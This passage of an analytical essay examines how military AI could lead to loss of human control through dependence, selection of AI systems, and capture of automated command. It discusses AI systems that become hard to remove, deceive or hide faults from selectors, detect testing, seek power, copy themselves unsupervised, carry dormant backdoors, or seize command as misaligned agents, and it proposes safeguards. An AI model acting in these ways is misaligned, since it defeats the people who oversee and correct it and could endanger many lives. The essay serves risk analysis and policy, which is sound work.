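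If a rival has a 2 percent chance of attacking in each of those nine years, the total risk is about 17 percent. Suppose keeping the AI instead carries a 0.5 percent risk each year of an equally bad disaster. Over 50 years, that adds up to 22 percent, so withdrawal is safer in the long run. But a government that looks only four years ahead compares an 8 percent chance of an attack with a 2 percent chance of a disaster, and keeps the AI. The next government faces the same choice with fewer trained people. These numbers are only illustrative, but a series of sensible short-term decisions can make a bad arrangement permanent in this way.

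The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is weak evidence about whether a state could give up military AI, because an army can change suppliers and remain just as dependent on the technology. Officials found other companies willing to supply AI on broader terms, so they did not have to bring back thousands of human analysts.

Dependence becomes dangerous when something goes wrong with a system that people rely on too much to switch off. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and authority to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think such a threat would very probably arise eventually. They give no probabilities, and their theoretical argument depends heavily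 on the assumption that people will keep giving the systems more authority.

Armed forces could preserve their ability to take decisions back from AI by keeping spare staff who can still do the work without it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that command intuition develops through practice and that working with AI gradually erodes it. In their account, officers get used to deferring to the machine, and a shared model replaces the different views that might have exposed its mistakes. If they are right, a list of reserve officers would not be enough. Those officers would need to run frequent exercises, and perhaps some real operations, with the AI switched off.

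Militaries can revive such skills after a gap. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. But this was one skill with good textbooks and few students, and the academy could revive it in peacetime without weakening the navy. Replacing thousands of people who can run a war together would be much harder.

Spare staff also can't take over from AI in every situation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that autonomy is especially useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can step in. A commander who no longer trusts a type of drone can stop launching it, but can't recall any that are already out of contact.

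Rivals could reduce their dependence on AI together, so that neither would be vulnerable while it rebuilt its human staff. Inspecting each other's software would be difficult, for the reasons given earlier, but they could more easily check that the other side has people who can do the work without AI. Each side could let observers watch an exercise in which a headquarters disconnects its AI and keeps working for a week. This would show that the headquarters can work without AI, though not that it would do so in a war.

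### Selection

The second route starts with competition among the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Its members must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because armed forces will want specialised versions, developers will base new models on old ones, and officials will copy the designs that work best and drop the rest.

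The traits that help a system spread need not be the ones its users want. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so built into daily operations that removing it would be very inconvenient. People are more likely to remove the first, so the second is more likely to shape later generations of AI. He expects competition to favour deception and the pursuit of power for similar reasons, and calls such traits "selfish" even if the system has no conscious intentions. An agent that has gained resources and influence is better at its job, so its owners have a reason to keep it. An agent may also gain an advantage by breaking rules whenever nobody will notice.

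A small difference in how often AI systems are retired can greatly change an army's mix of systems over time, even if nobody decides to favour one kind. Suppose that 1 percent of an army's AI systems are unusually hard to remove. Each year the army retires 20 percent of its ordinary systems but only 10 percent of the hard-to-remove ones, and replaces the losses with copies of the survivors. The ratio of hard-to-remove to ordinary systems then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, every year. The hard-to-remove systems make up about 10 percent of the total after 20 years and 53 percent after 40.

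This falls far short of machines taking power. Old software often survives because replacing it is a nuisance. The US nuclear force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, though the disks had no influence over their operators. For selection to cause a lasting loss of control, the systems must also be capable agents that can use their position to gain more influence, the harmful traits must carry over from one generation to the next, and people must either fail to notice those traits or find them too difficult or expensive to remove.

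In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich question whether selection would work this way. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domesticated animals meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent being chooses which ones breed. People decide which AI models to develop, release and discard, so competition could favour obedience instead.

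Boudry and Friederich apply the idea of domestication to armed forces. If a military bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible, the systems would still be domesticated in the sense that people would control their reproduction. They stress that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and those dogs sometimes attack their owners. But a system that is very good at killing an enemy need not have any tendency to take over from its commanders.

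They also observe that competition has made some technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and one with a bad record can lose customers. This comparison is less reassuring for armed forces, because in a war the pressure comes from an enemy instead of customers. That pressure favors effective weapons, even if they endanger the side that owns them. Commanders would quickly withdraw a drone that attacked its own troops, but they might be much slower to withdraw one that won battles and had a subtler fault.

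A cunning AI system might hide its faults from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to do so, but say that this assumes the selfishness the argument is supposed to explain. Their reply works against a purely evolutionary account, but the selfishness could still come from somewhere else, such as a flaw in training. Some AI researchers also expect capable systems to seek power because staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry responds that this idea, known as instrumental convergence, rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

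The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have defended the evolutionary worry in a paper. They argue that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They add that even if companies breed obedient models, adversaries may later select for offensive ability.

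Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He adds that human adversaries would still select the traits they want in AI, as breeders do, so any harm would come from their intentions and not from blind evolution. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program has one narrow task and nothing to gain outside the game. An AI system that plans military campaigns and assigns supplies could have many ways to increase its influence. But Boudry is right that greater ability does not by itself create a wish to use it against people.

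Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision. Attempts to destroy them would leave the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks something like this will plausibly happen eventually, by accident or on purpose, but he expects defenders to hold it in check, as they have with computer viruses. Armed forces have an unusual reason to take the risk, because a weapon that copies itself can reach computers its makers can't. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and became public in 2010, spread to many computers that were not its target. An AI successor that rewrote its own code might also evolve, which Stuxnet could not do.

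Selection stays reversible only if people control which systems get copied and treat difficulty of removal as a defect. In the example above, the hard-to-remove systems lose their whole advantage if inspectors find and withdraw one in nine of the survivors each year. An army could do this by switching off each system for a trial period before renewing it, and rejecting those it could not manage without. It would also need a replacement ready, preferably from another supplier. If a war makes the trial too risky, hard-to-remove systems regain their advantage.

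### Capture

A force could also stay fully automated and obedient but start taking orders from the wrong source. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how automation makes this easier. An ordinary army depends on subordinates carrying out orders, but they also have a little room to use their own judgement. They can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so they won't all automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

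This independence has helped stop a coup before. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent troops into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Automation can remove the protection of human hesitation one level of command at a time. Under the "loyal wingman" model, one pilot directs several drones in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then replace the pilot, turning an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" into tasks for a whole swarm. Other machines could coordinate several swarms. In the extreme case, one person commands a force that carries out every order, and whoever seizes that position controls the whole force.

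Torges names three parties that might seize control: an outside enemy who hacks the system, an insider who stages a coup, and a misaligned AI system that already holds a command position. A hacker might tamper with the system long before the attack. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes how an adversary could plant a hidden behaviour that stays dormant during testing and appears only under certain conditions, such as an instruction to target friendly forces. Hendrycks and colleagues add in the Overview that AI weapons would make a loss of control deadlier. An AI system that already controls missiles would not need to find a way to hurt people, as one that escaped from a company's computers would.

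The risk depends on how much of the force a captor can reach at once. Suppose an army has 20 automated brigades and a captor needs at least 15 of them to overpower the rest. Each separately secured command system has an independent 10 percent chance of falling to the captor:

| Separate command systems | Brigades under each | Chance of losing at least one system | Chance of losing 15 or more brigades |
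|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% | Almost zero |

Dividing command among 20 AI systems makes it more likely that some will be captured, but far less likely that all will be. This works only if the systems don't share a weakness. If all 20 run the same software and one flaw leaves them all open to capture, the chance of losing everything goes back to 10 percent. An army could create this problem without noticing if it buys the same AI model for every brigade because that is cheaper and easier to coordinate.

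Even a total capture of an automated force might not last. Drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and people still provide most of these. A hacker could do terrible damage in an afternoon, then lose the force when its supplies ran out. A misaligned AI system would also need automated factories and transport, or enough frightened people to keep working for it. A human coup leader would have an advantage, since officials, police and business owners may cooperate with a new government once it looks secure. A coup is therefore the easiest capture to imagine lasting for decades, although it would leave a few people, rather than machines, in control.

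Torges draws safeguards from nuclear command. *Integrity of command* means that weapons act only on genuine orders, and cryptographic codes can help verify them. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one position can control, as in the divided army above. *Soundness of command* guards against bad orders from a genuine commander, either by requiring a second person to agree or by having subordinates, human or artificial, refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Separate human-led forces would also help, since people could use them to retake control of the automated ones.

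### Why armed forces want obedient machines

Armed forces have strong reasons to prevent most of this themselves. Command depends on obedience, and no general wants a weapon that might ignore orders or work for the enemy. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that authority, direction and control are central to how the American military defines command. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials objected even to a supplier's openly stated limits, so they would presumably object much more to a system with aims of its own.

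The prospect of losing control may also make leaders slower to delegate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI's added risks could make people more cautious about using algorithms for tasks such as early warning. It suggests that this view and the more pessimistic one may each be correct at different stages of a technology's life. If officers drop their checks after years without trouble, as Hendrycks expects, they would be least careful when a major war exposed a fault that had never appeared before.

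This preference for obedience is a good argument against the simplest form of the selection route. An army that saw a system resisting its orders would almost certainly remove it, whatever its other strengths. The argument is weaker when the army can't see the fault, and tests may not reveal it, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Making AI systems obedient does little to keep an army from depending on them, because the systems that have always followed orders may be the hardest to give up. Obedience can also make a coup easier. According to Torges, commanders have good reason to adopt integrity of command and containment, which protect their authority from hackers and misaligned systems. They often resist soundness of command because it limits them, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

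Pressure for that last safeguard may therefore have to come from outside the armed forces. ARI wants the US Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness. A legal minimum would keep some people in positions where they could refuse an order, and a leader who wanted to remove them would have to change the law or openly break it. It would not guarantee independent judgement, since those people might approve everything the machine proposed.

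## Did the overviews treat this as racing, misuse or loss of control?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat automated war as a product of *racing*, competition that pushes rivals to use AI in ways that are bad for all of them. Other surveys put similar material under *misuse*, deliberate harm that a person, group or state causes with AI, or under loss of control. Several of them split the argument across two or more headings and left out the idea of an accidental war.

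*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, described the same danger a year before the Overview. The table compares it with four surveys from 2023, including the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* and the first version of the consensus paper, titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023).

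| Text | War between automated forces | Handing decisions to AI | Competition between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Weaponization | Enfeeblement | Institutional and societal risks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | AI race | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponization, with nothing on accidental escalation | Diffusion of responsibility, for companies only | No heading of its own |
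| Bengio and colleagues | A harm especially "in the hands of a few powerful actors" | A step towards irreversible loss of control | A pressure that makes other risks worse |
| UK government | Not discussed | Loss of control | Cross-cutting risk factor |

### From weaponization to racing

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed eight speculative hazards. In the entry on weaponization, they warned that an accident in an automated retaliation system "could rapidly escalate and give rise to a major war". The same entry covers AI pilots, AI-designed chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks and talk among military leaders of giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos. It groups these dangers by technology rather than motive, so it can include both an accidental war and a terrorist attack. But elsewhere in the paper, they introduced weaponization by describing malicious actors who repurpose AI, which on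 its own would suggest misuse.

The loss of human control appears in a different entry, on *enfeeblement*, in which people who depend on machines lose skills and the ability to govern themselves. The passage on how organisations may "voluntarily cede control to AI systems in order to keep up" is about jobs and industries and does not mention armies. The AI arms race appears in a separate list, which sorts risks by whether they concern a single system, the organisation that operates it or society as a whole. A reader in 2022 would have had to combine three passages from two lists to see how rivalry could lead to delegation and then to an accidental war.

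The Overview covers all of this in one place because Hendrycks and colleagues sorted risks by cause. They call malicious use "intentional", the AI race "environmental/structural", organisational risks "accidental" and rogue AIs "internal". Military AI therefore now comes under the AI race, a heading that describes why armies build it rather than what they build. They define the race as competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely, "despite this being in no one's best interest", which closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma.

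A flash war begins with a malfunction, so it could also count as an organisational risk, a category that includes accidents caused by the complexity of AI. Racing is still a reasonable category for automated retaliation, since retaliation requires a rival. It fits other military uses less well, because the pressure to automate can arise without an enemy that has advanced AI. Jamming pushed Ukraine towards autonomous guidance, and Israel wanted more targets than its analysts could find.

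The heading also doesn't fit deliberate aggression. In the military section, Hendrycks and colleagues describe an aggressive nation that attacks with machines to spare its soldiers. That nation uses AI to cause harm on purpose, which matches their definition of malicious use. Their chapter on malicious use does cover governments, but mainly those that use AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. They therefore class a government's use of AI against another country as racing, even though they class its use against the government's own citizens as malicious.

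The overviews do acknowledge that the harms cross their categories when they call autonomous weapons an on-ramp to malicious use, accidents and loss of control. Racing explains why a particular model of drone exists, but not what goes wrong with it. Terrorists could acquire it, a software fault could make it attack its owners, or a rogue AI system that had broken into the command network could give it orders.

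### The consensus paper and the British paper

Bengio and colleagues discuss both automated war and military delegation under one heading, "Societal-scale risks". They write that AI could worsen global inequities or "facilitate automated warfare, customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance", especially if a few powerful actors control it. People manipulate and surveil others deliberately, so this list is closer to misuse than to racing. Yet one of the two works cited for it is the Overview, where automated war is a result of racing. The word "especially" allows for causes other than concentrated control, but Bengio and colleagues do not name any.

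The paper's warning that armed forces might have to cut human checks comes five paragraphs later and is immediately followed by one about irreversible loss of control. The abstract also separates social harms and malicious uses from loss of human control. The paper never states that an army with fewer human checks might start a war by mistake, although it contains both parts of that argument.

They also describe a third military danger, in which AI systems with undesirable goals exploit security holes in military computers and threaten people with autonomous weapons. The Overview's category for this would be rogue AIs. This one short paper therefore covers misuse, loss of control and also racing, if its remarks about developers who neglect safety "to win the AI race" count as racing.

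The UK government used the headings societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It treated competition as a *cross-cutting risk factor*, a condition that can make many risks worse, mainly meaning competition among companies that under-invest in safety, though it also mentioned collective action problems among countries. It put the handover of decisions to AI for economic and geopolitical reasons under loss of control. It came closest to describing a flash war in a sentence under misuse, about AI systems that might both conduct cyberattacks and defend against them "with reduced human oversight at each step". This describes automated systems on both sides, but the paper does not discuss how their exchange might escalate.

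The summit's agenda left even less room for the subject. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* listed misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus, and referred to combating misuse "by non-state actors". War between two automated forces operating as their governments ordered fit neither area, because the forces would belong to states and remain under their control. The document added that this focus was not meant to minimise wider risks to society.

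### Running a war through TASRA's decision tree

Critch and Russell start from any case in which AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society, then ask up to five questions about who is accountable:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
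3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

The method comes from safety engineering, where a tree of yes-or-no questions ensures that every possible failure falls into some category. Critch and Russell concede that covering every case does not make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be uninformative.

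Suppose that country A's automated defences mistake a training flight for an attack and fire, country B's defences fire back, and a war follows. If the harm is the war as a whole, no unified group created the technology responsible, because A and B each built half of it, so the war is Type 1 by the first question alone. Critch and Russell also classify the 2010 Flash Crash as Type 1, because the trading algorithms involved came from many companies. They describe Type 1 as a hedge because all the other types assume creators with identifiable intentions, and some harms have no such creators.

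The harm done by A's army, classified on its own, is Type 6. The army is a unified group that expected its weapons to have a major impact, knew that they were risky, meant them to harm an enemy and was acting for a state. The same reasoning makes the harm done by B's army Type 6, even though the war as a whole is Type 1.

The fourth question can produce yet another answer. A's government may have built its system purely as a deterrent, intending harm only if B attacked first. If this conditional intention does not count, A's system belongs under willful indifference, even though its makers may have worried about the danger for years. The radar software that misread the flight may also have been made by different people than the missiles were. If its engineers thought that better radar would make war less likely, they produced a Type 3 harm. And if A's army had connected its weapons to a language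 model that a company built for office work, the company might have produced a Type 2 harm, because the tree classifies harms by what the creators expected, not by what the army did with their product.

Each answer identifies a different group that could have acted otherwise, so this flexibility is not necessarily a fault. But the tree sorts harms reliably only after somebody has chosen which technology and which creators to ask about, and for a war between two automated forces, that choice largely determines the category.

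The text under each type, which matters more to most readers than the logic of the tree, leaves out accidental war. The stories under Type 1 are about employment, crime and automated companies. Under Type 6, Critch and Russell warn that drone battles could escalate to mass killing, but they do not discuss automated systems that escalate a conflict by mistake. They also include the Flash Crash but do not connect it to war.

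Oddly, the story in which AI makes wars more common is under Type 3. In "The Corrupt Mediator", governments adopt a company's AI tool to negotiate laws and treaties. The tool learns to keep the negotiators engaged, so it settles their immediate disputes while making the agreements increasingly complicated. Governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars become more frequent because countries have less reason to cooperate. Nobody in the story builds or automates a weapon. The story is also a warning about the kind of mediation tool that Critch and Russell recommend under Type 6 for preventing war.

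### Structural risk

Critch and Russell cite Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's 2019 Lawfare essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, for the idea behind Type 1. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a system fails or a person abuses it. A *structural risk* comes from the incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one actor's intent or one system's fault.

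Before the First World War, railways let armies mobilise faster, which gave each government a reason to mobilise before its enemies did. This made crises more dangerous even though the trains ran properly and nobody misused them. Automated forces could have the same effect if each government feared that the other's machines would strike first.

One way to test whether a risk is structural is to replace one actor with a more careful one and see whether the danger goes away. In the retaliation model described earlier, two countries, A and B, each overestimate the damage from an attack by 10 percent, and the violence grows 45-fold in 20 rounds. If A corrects its error completely and B does not, the violence still grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, or almost sevenfold over 20 rounds. A could stop the escalation only by answering each attack with less than about 91 percent of that attack's strength,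 and its generals would probably see that as weakness.

The Overview, by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls the AI race structural, referring to the period before a war, when competition pushes states to automate. TASRA, by Critch and Russell, also has a structural category, but it covers harm that no single party caused. A flash war is structural in both senses. If an army skips safety tests out of fear of a rival and then kills its own soldiers with a faulty drone, the accident is structural only in the Overview's sense, because that army is clearly responsible.

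The label "structural" can also become too broad to be useful. Almost every accident has some time or money pressure behind it, and almost every crime has a social background. If the label covers all of these, it does not distinguish a flash war from a bus crash. The replacement test does distinguish them, because a better-maintained bus would usually have prevented the crash.

### Where later taxonomies put it

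By 2024 there were so many lists of AI risks that researchers at MIT and elsewhere began to catalogue them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting database in *The AI Risk Repository*. It was first released in August 2024 and now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted by cause and, separately, into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

Their domains divide up the argument that the Overview had assembled:

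- Autonomous weapons belong to "Malicious actors & misuse". Slattery and colleagues also discuss AI control of nuclear weapons there, citing Hendrycks and Mazeika.
- Competition between developers or states belongs to "Socioeconomic & environmental harm". For this subdomain they draw heavily on the Overview, though mostly on its account of markets and companies.
- Organisations that hand control to AI to stay competitive belong to "Human-computer interaction".
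- Cascading failures among several AI systems belong to "AI system safety, failures & limitations", in a subdomain for multi-agent risks.

A risk can belong to more than one domain, so people can still connect the parts under this arrangement. But multi-agent risks, the subdomain that best describes a flash war, is one of the least common. Only 7 percent of the documents, or about five, cover it.

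Slattery and colleagues put autonomous weapons under misuse because, in most cases, they think of the risks as coming from "purposeful decisions made by humans controlling the weapons". They accept that such weapons may also fail as other AI systems do, and that the resulting harm would not be limited to malicious actors. Their reasoning fits a government that sends drones to kill its opponents. It fits poorly when a false alarm triggers a war, because the humans in charge chose to automate without choosing to start the war.

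The classification by cause has a similar difficulty. For each risk, it requires a single answer on who caused it (human, AI or other), whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A flash war would plausibly count as unintentional and after deployment. Its cause is probably best coded as "other", which includes harm from the interaction of humans and AI. Slattery and colleagues put 21 percent of the risks they coded in that category, and they acknowledge that their scheme simplifies cases in which human decisions and machine behaviour combine.

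Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to avoid such forced choices by rating each risk on seven scales, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it involves one agent or several, and whether it follows a linear path or involves feedback loops. The parts of an automated war still fall into three of the paper's six categories. Chin mentions autonomous weapons alongside cyberattacks, as a danger that is intentional, involves a single agent and follows a linear path to harm. War that grows out of an AI race is a "geopolitical risk", which is unintentional and full of feedback loops. Chin uses the Flash Crash as the historical precedent for *gradual* loss of control.

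A crash that took minutes can still be called gradual because, as Chin points out, the market had moved to automated trading over years, and the crash exposed a weakness that had built up over that time. Similarly, officers might give up their checks over 20 years, resulting in a war that takes 20 minutes. A classification based on speed would put the handover and the war in separate categories, although the first makes the second possible.

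Other recent risk classifications give the subject little space. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has a heading for structural risks but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which a developer can do more about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has no category for war between automated forces. The EU's AI Act, which the code supports, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

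### Who is responsible

The choice of label affects whom people blame. Calling an event misuse suggests that the person who gave the order is at fault, while calling it an accident suggests that the people who built, tested or operated the machine are. Calling it a result of racing spreads the blame among governments that failed to agree on limits, and some of them may prefer that.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a commander could use automation to escape blame for civilian deaths. Soldiers can sometimes fight more effectively if they ignore civilian casualties, and fear of prosecution is one reason their leaders do not let them. Automation weakens that fear because a commander could report misuse as an accident by attributing the deaths to a machine failure.

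Suppose an officer can choose how confident targeting software must be before it attacks. If its estimates are accurate, a threshold of 90 percent means that at most one target in ten is wrong, on average. If the officer lowers the threshold to 60 percent to get faster results, up to four in ten may be wrong. The additional civilian deaths look like technical errors, even though the software works as its designers intended.

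The excuse fails if investigators can see who changed the setting. A computer can record every order and adjustment, whereas soldiers forget things and protect one another, so automation could make some war crimes easier to prove. But the army would have to keep the records and hand them over, and an army that wanted to hide a crime would have reasons to do neither. Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite a case in which a commander has escaped punishment this way, so their claim is plausible but untested.

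Even a real malfunction would not remove all responsibility, because under international law a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whatever an individual officer intended. Criminal liability is harder to establish. A commander can be liable for crimes by subordinates that he should have prevented, but lawyers disagree about how to apply this rule to a machine, which cannot commit a crime. After a flash war, both states might owe compensation for unlawful attacks even if no court could convict anyone.

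Governments could use the racing label as an excuse, as commanders might use the accident label, by claiming that competition left them no choice. But competition can pressure a government without forcing it to automate. In the two-state game described earlier, a leader who thought extinction more than 5.4 times as bad as defeat would do better to show restraint even if the rival automated. Two governments can also each be fully responsible for the same war. If either could have prevented it by keeping a human check on retaliation, each is to blame for removing that check.

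### Whether aligned AI would remove the danger

Alignment is the obvious remedy if the danger is that a rogue AI system will seize an army's weapons. It does much less against misuse, since a system aligned with an aggressor helps the aggressor. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that malicious actors could do great harm even if researchers solved alignment and the superpowers agreed not to build destructive AI.

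It also does little about interactions between rivals. Critch and Russell complain that most technical research on such risks has concentrated on a single misaligned system. Harm can also come from interactions among several systems or from the misuse of "otherwise 'aligned' systems". They use the term *multi/multi delegation* for cases where many people rely on many AI systems, and note that these systems can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each undoing the others' work. Two military systems could each be fully aligned with their own government and still fight a war that neither government wanted.

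Alignment could remove part of the danger, which is a good reason to want it in military systems. A government that orders immediate retaliation presumably does not want to retaliate against a false alarm. A capable, well-aligned system might understand this and treat a strange signal with suspicion, as Petrov did. It might also recognise that the enemy's first shots were probably a mistake. However, checking takes time, and governments automate retaliation because they think they have none. An officer who demanded a response within ten seconds would in effect be telling the system not to check.

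Better alignment could even increase the number of failures by making armies more willing to delegate. If it halves the failure rate for each decision, and an army then delegates three times as many decisions, total failures rise by half. The effect on safety also depends on how serious each failure is, and an army that trusted its systems more would probably give them more important decisions.

### What counts as evidence

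The evidence to look for depends on the label. Researchers who worry about racing study budgets, military doctrine and how often officials waive safety tests. Those who worry about misuse study possible attackers' motives and the weapons they can get. For loss of control, the useful evidence is whether people can still overrule a system and whether the system ever resists.

The testimony about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, is poor evidence of an AI race, because Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to keep up with. How strongly it supports a charge of misuse depends on what the officers knew about the errors and what they intended. It is stronger evidence that people can approve a machine's decisions with hardly any thought, which is a step towards loss of control. But the army could have stopped using Lavender whenever it chose, so its control had weakened but was not lost.

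A badly chosen label can also reassure people who should be worried. Scharre's figures on military spending suggest there is no arms race in the strict sense, but they don't measure how many human checks armies have removed. Similarly, tests of a single model are useful evidence about rogue or aggressive AI but are little help in predicting how two models would respond to each other.

### One category or several

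The main reason to treat military AI as a single category is that the same institutions handle all of it. Armed forces buy the systems, test them in secret and operate them under the laws of war, and people who want to change how they do so usually have to persuade the same defence ministries. Maas (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, treats military AI as one category. He argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has overshadowed a much wider range of military uses, from logistics and training to communications and cyberwarfare, and that these uses may create many new risks for society.

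A single category also makes the whole argument easier to follow. Among the texts in the table, only the Overview covers military AI in one section and explains how delegation could lead to an accidental war. The others contain parts of this explanation but don't connect them. This suggests that a single category helps but doesn't prove it, because the Overview is also much longer than the consensus paper and had more room for the explanation.

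One reason to place a war in several categories is that it can have several causes, each of them necessary. Hendrycks and Mazeika made this point about accidents in general. They criticised older methods that trace a failure to one "root cause", and recommended asking how various factors contributed to it. The Overview partly returns to the older approach by dividing risk into four sources.

Suppose that of 100 possible automated wars, 80 would not happen without competitive pressure, 60 without a malfunction, and 20 without a misaligned system. These figures add up to 160 because many of the wars need more than one of the three. If each war is put under a single heading, the figures add up to only 100, and at least one of them understates how many wars a remedy could prevent. For example, counting every war that involves competition as racing would leave at most 20 for malfunctions, though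 better engineering could prevent 60.

The racing label can encourage the behaviour it describes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are using "the pretense of an AI arms race", together with speculative existential risks, to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. It cites a 2025 work by Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among writings that hold that rapid adoption gives America an advantage. In the Overview, Hendrycks and his co-authors used the idea of a race to argue for regulation and international coordination, but a reader who accepts that there is a race can conclude instead that the important thing is to win it. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which described an arms race and listed testing rules among the obstacles to remove, is consistent with this worry, although it does not show that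 the label caused the policy.

These arguments are compatible if military AI is treated as a single subject in which each step has its own cause. An army may automate because of competition, the first shot may come from an engineering fault, and the shooting may spread because two systems interact. The term "misuse" would then apply only to a government that meant to attack or a commander who blamed a malfunction to hide a crime, and a war could be catastrophic without either.
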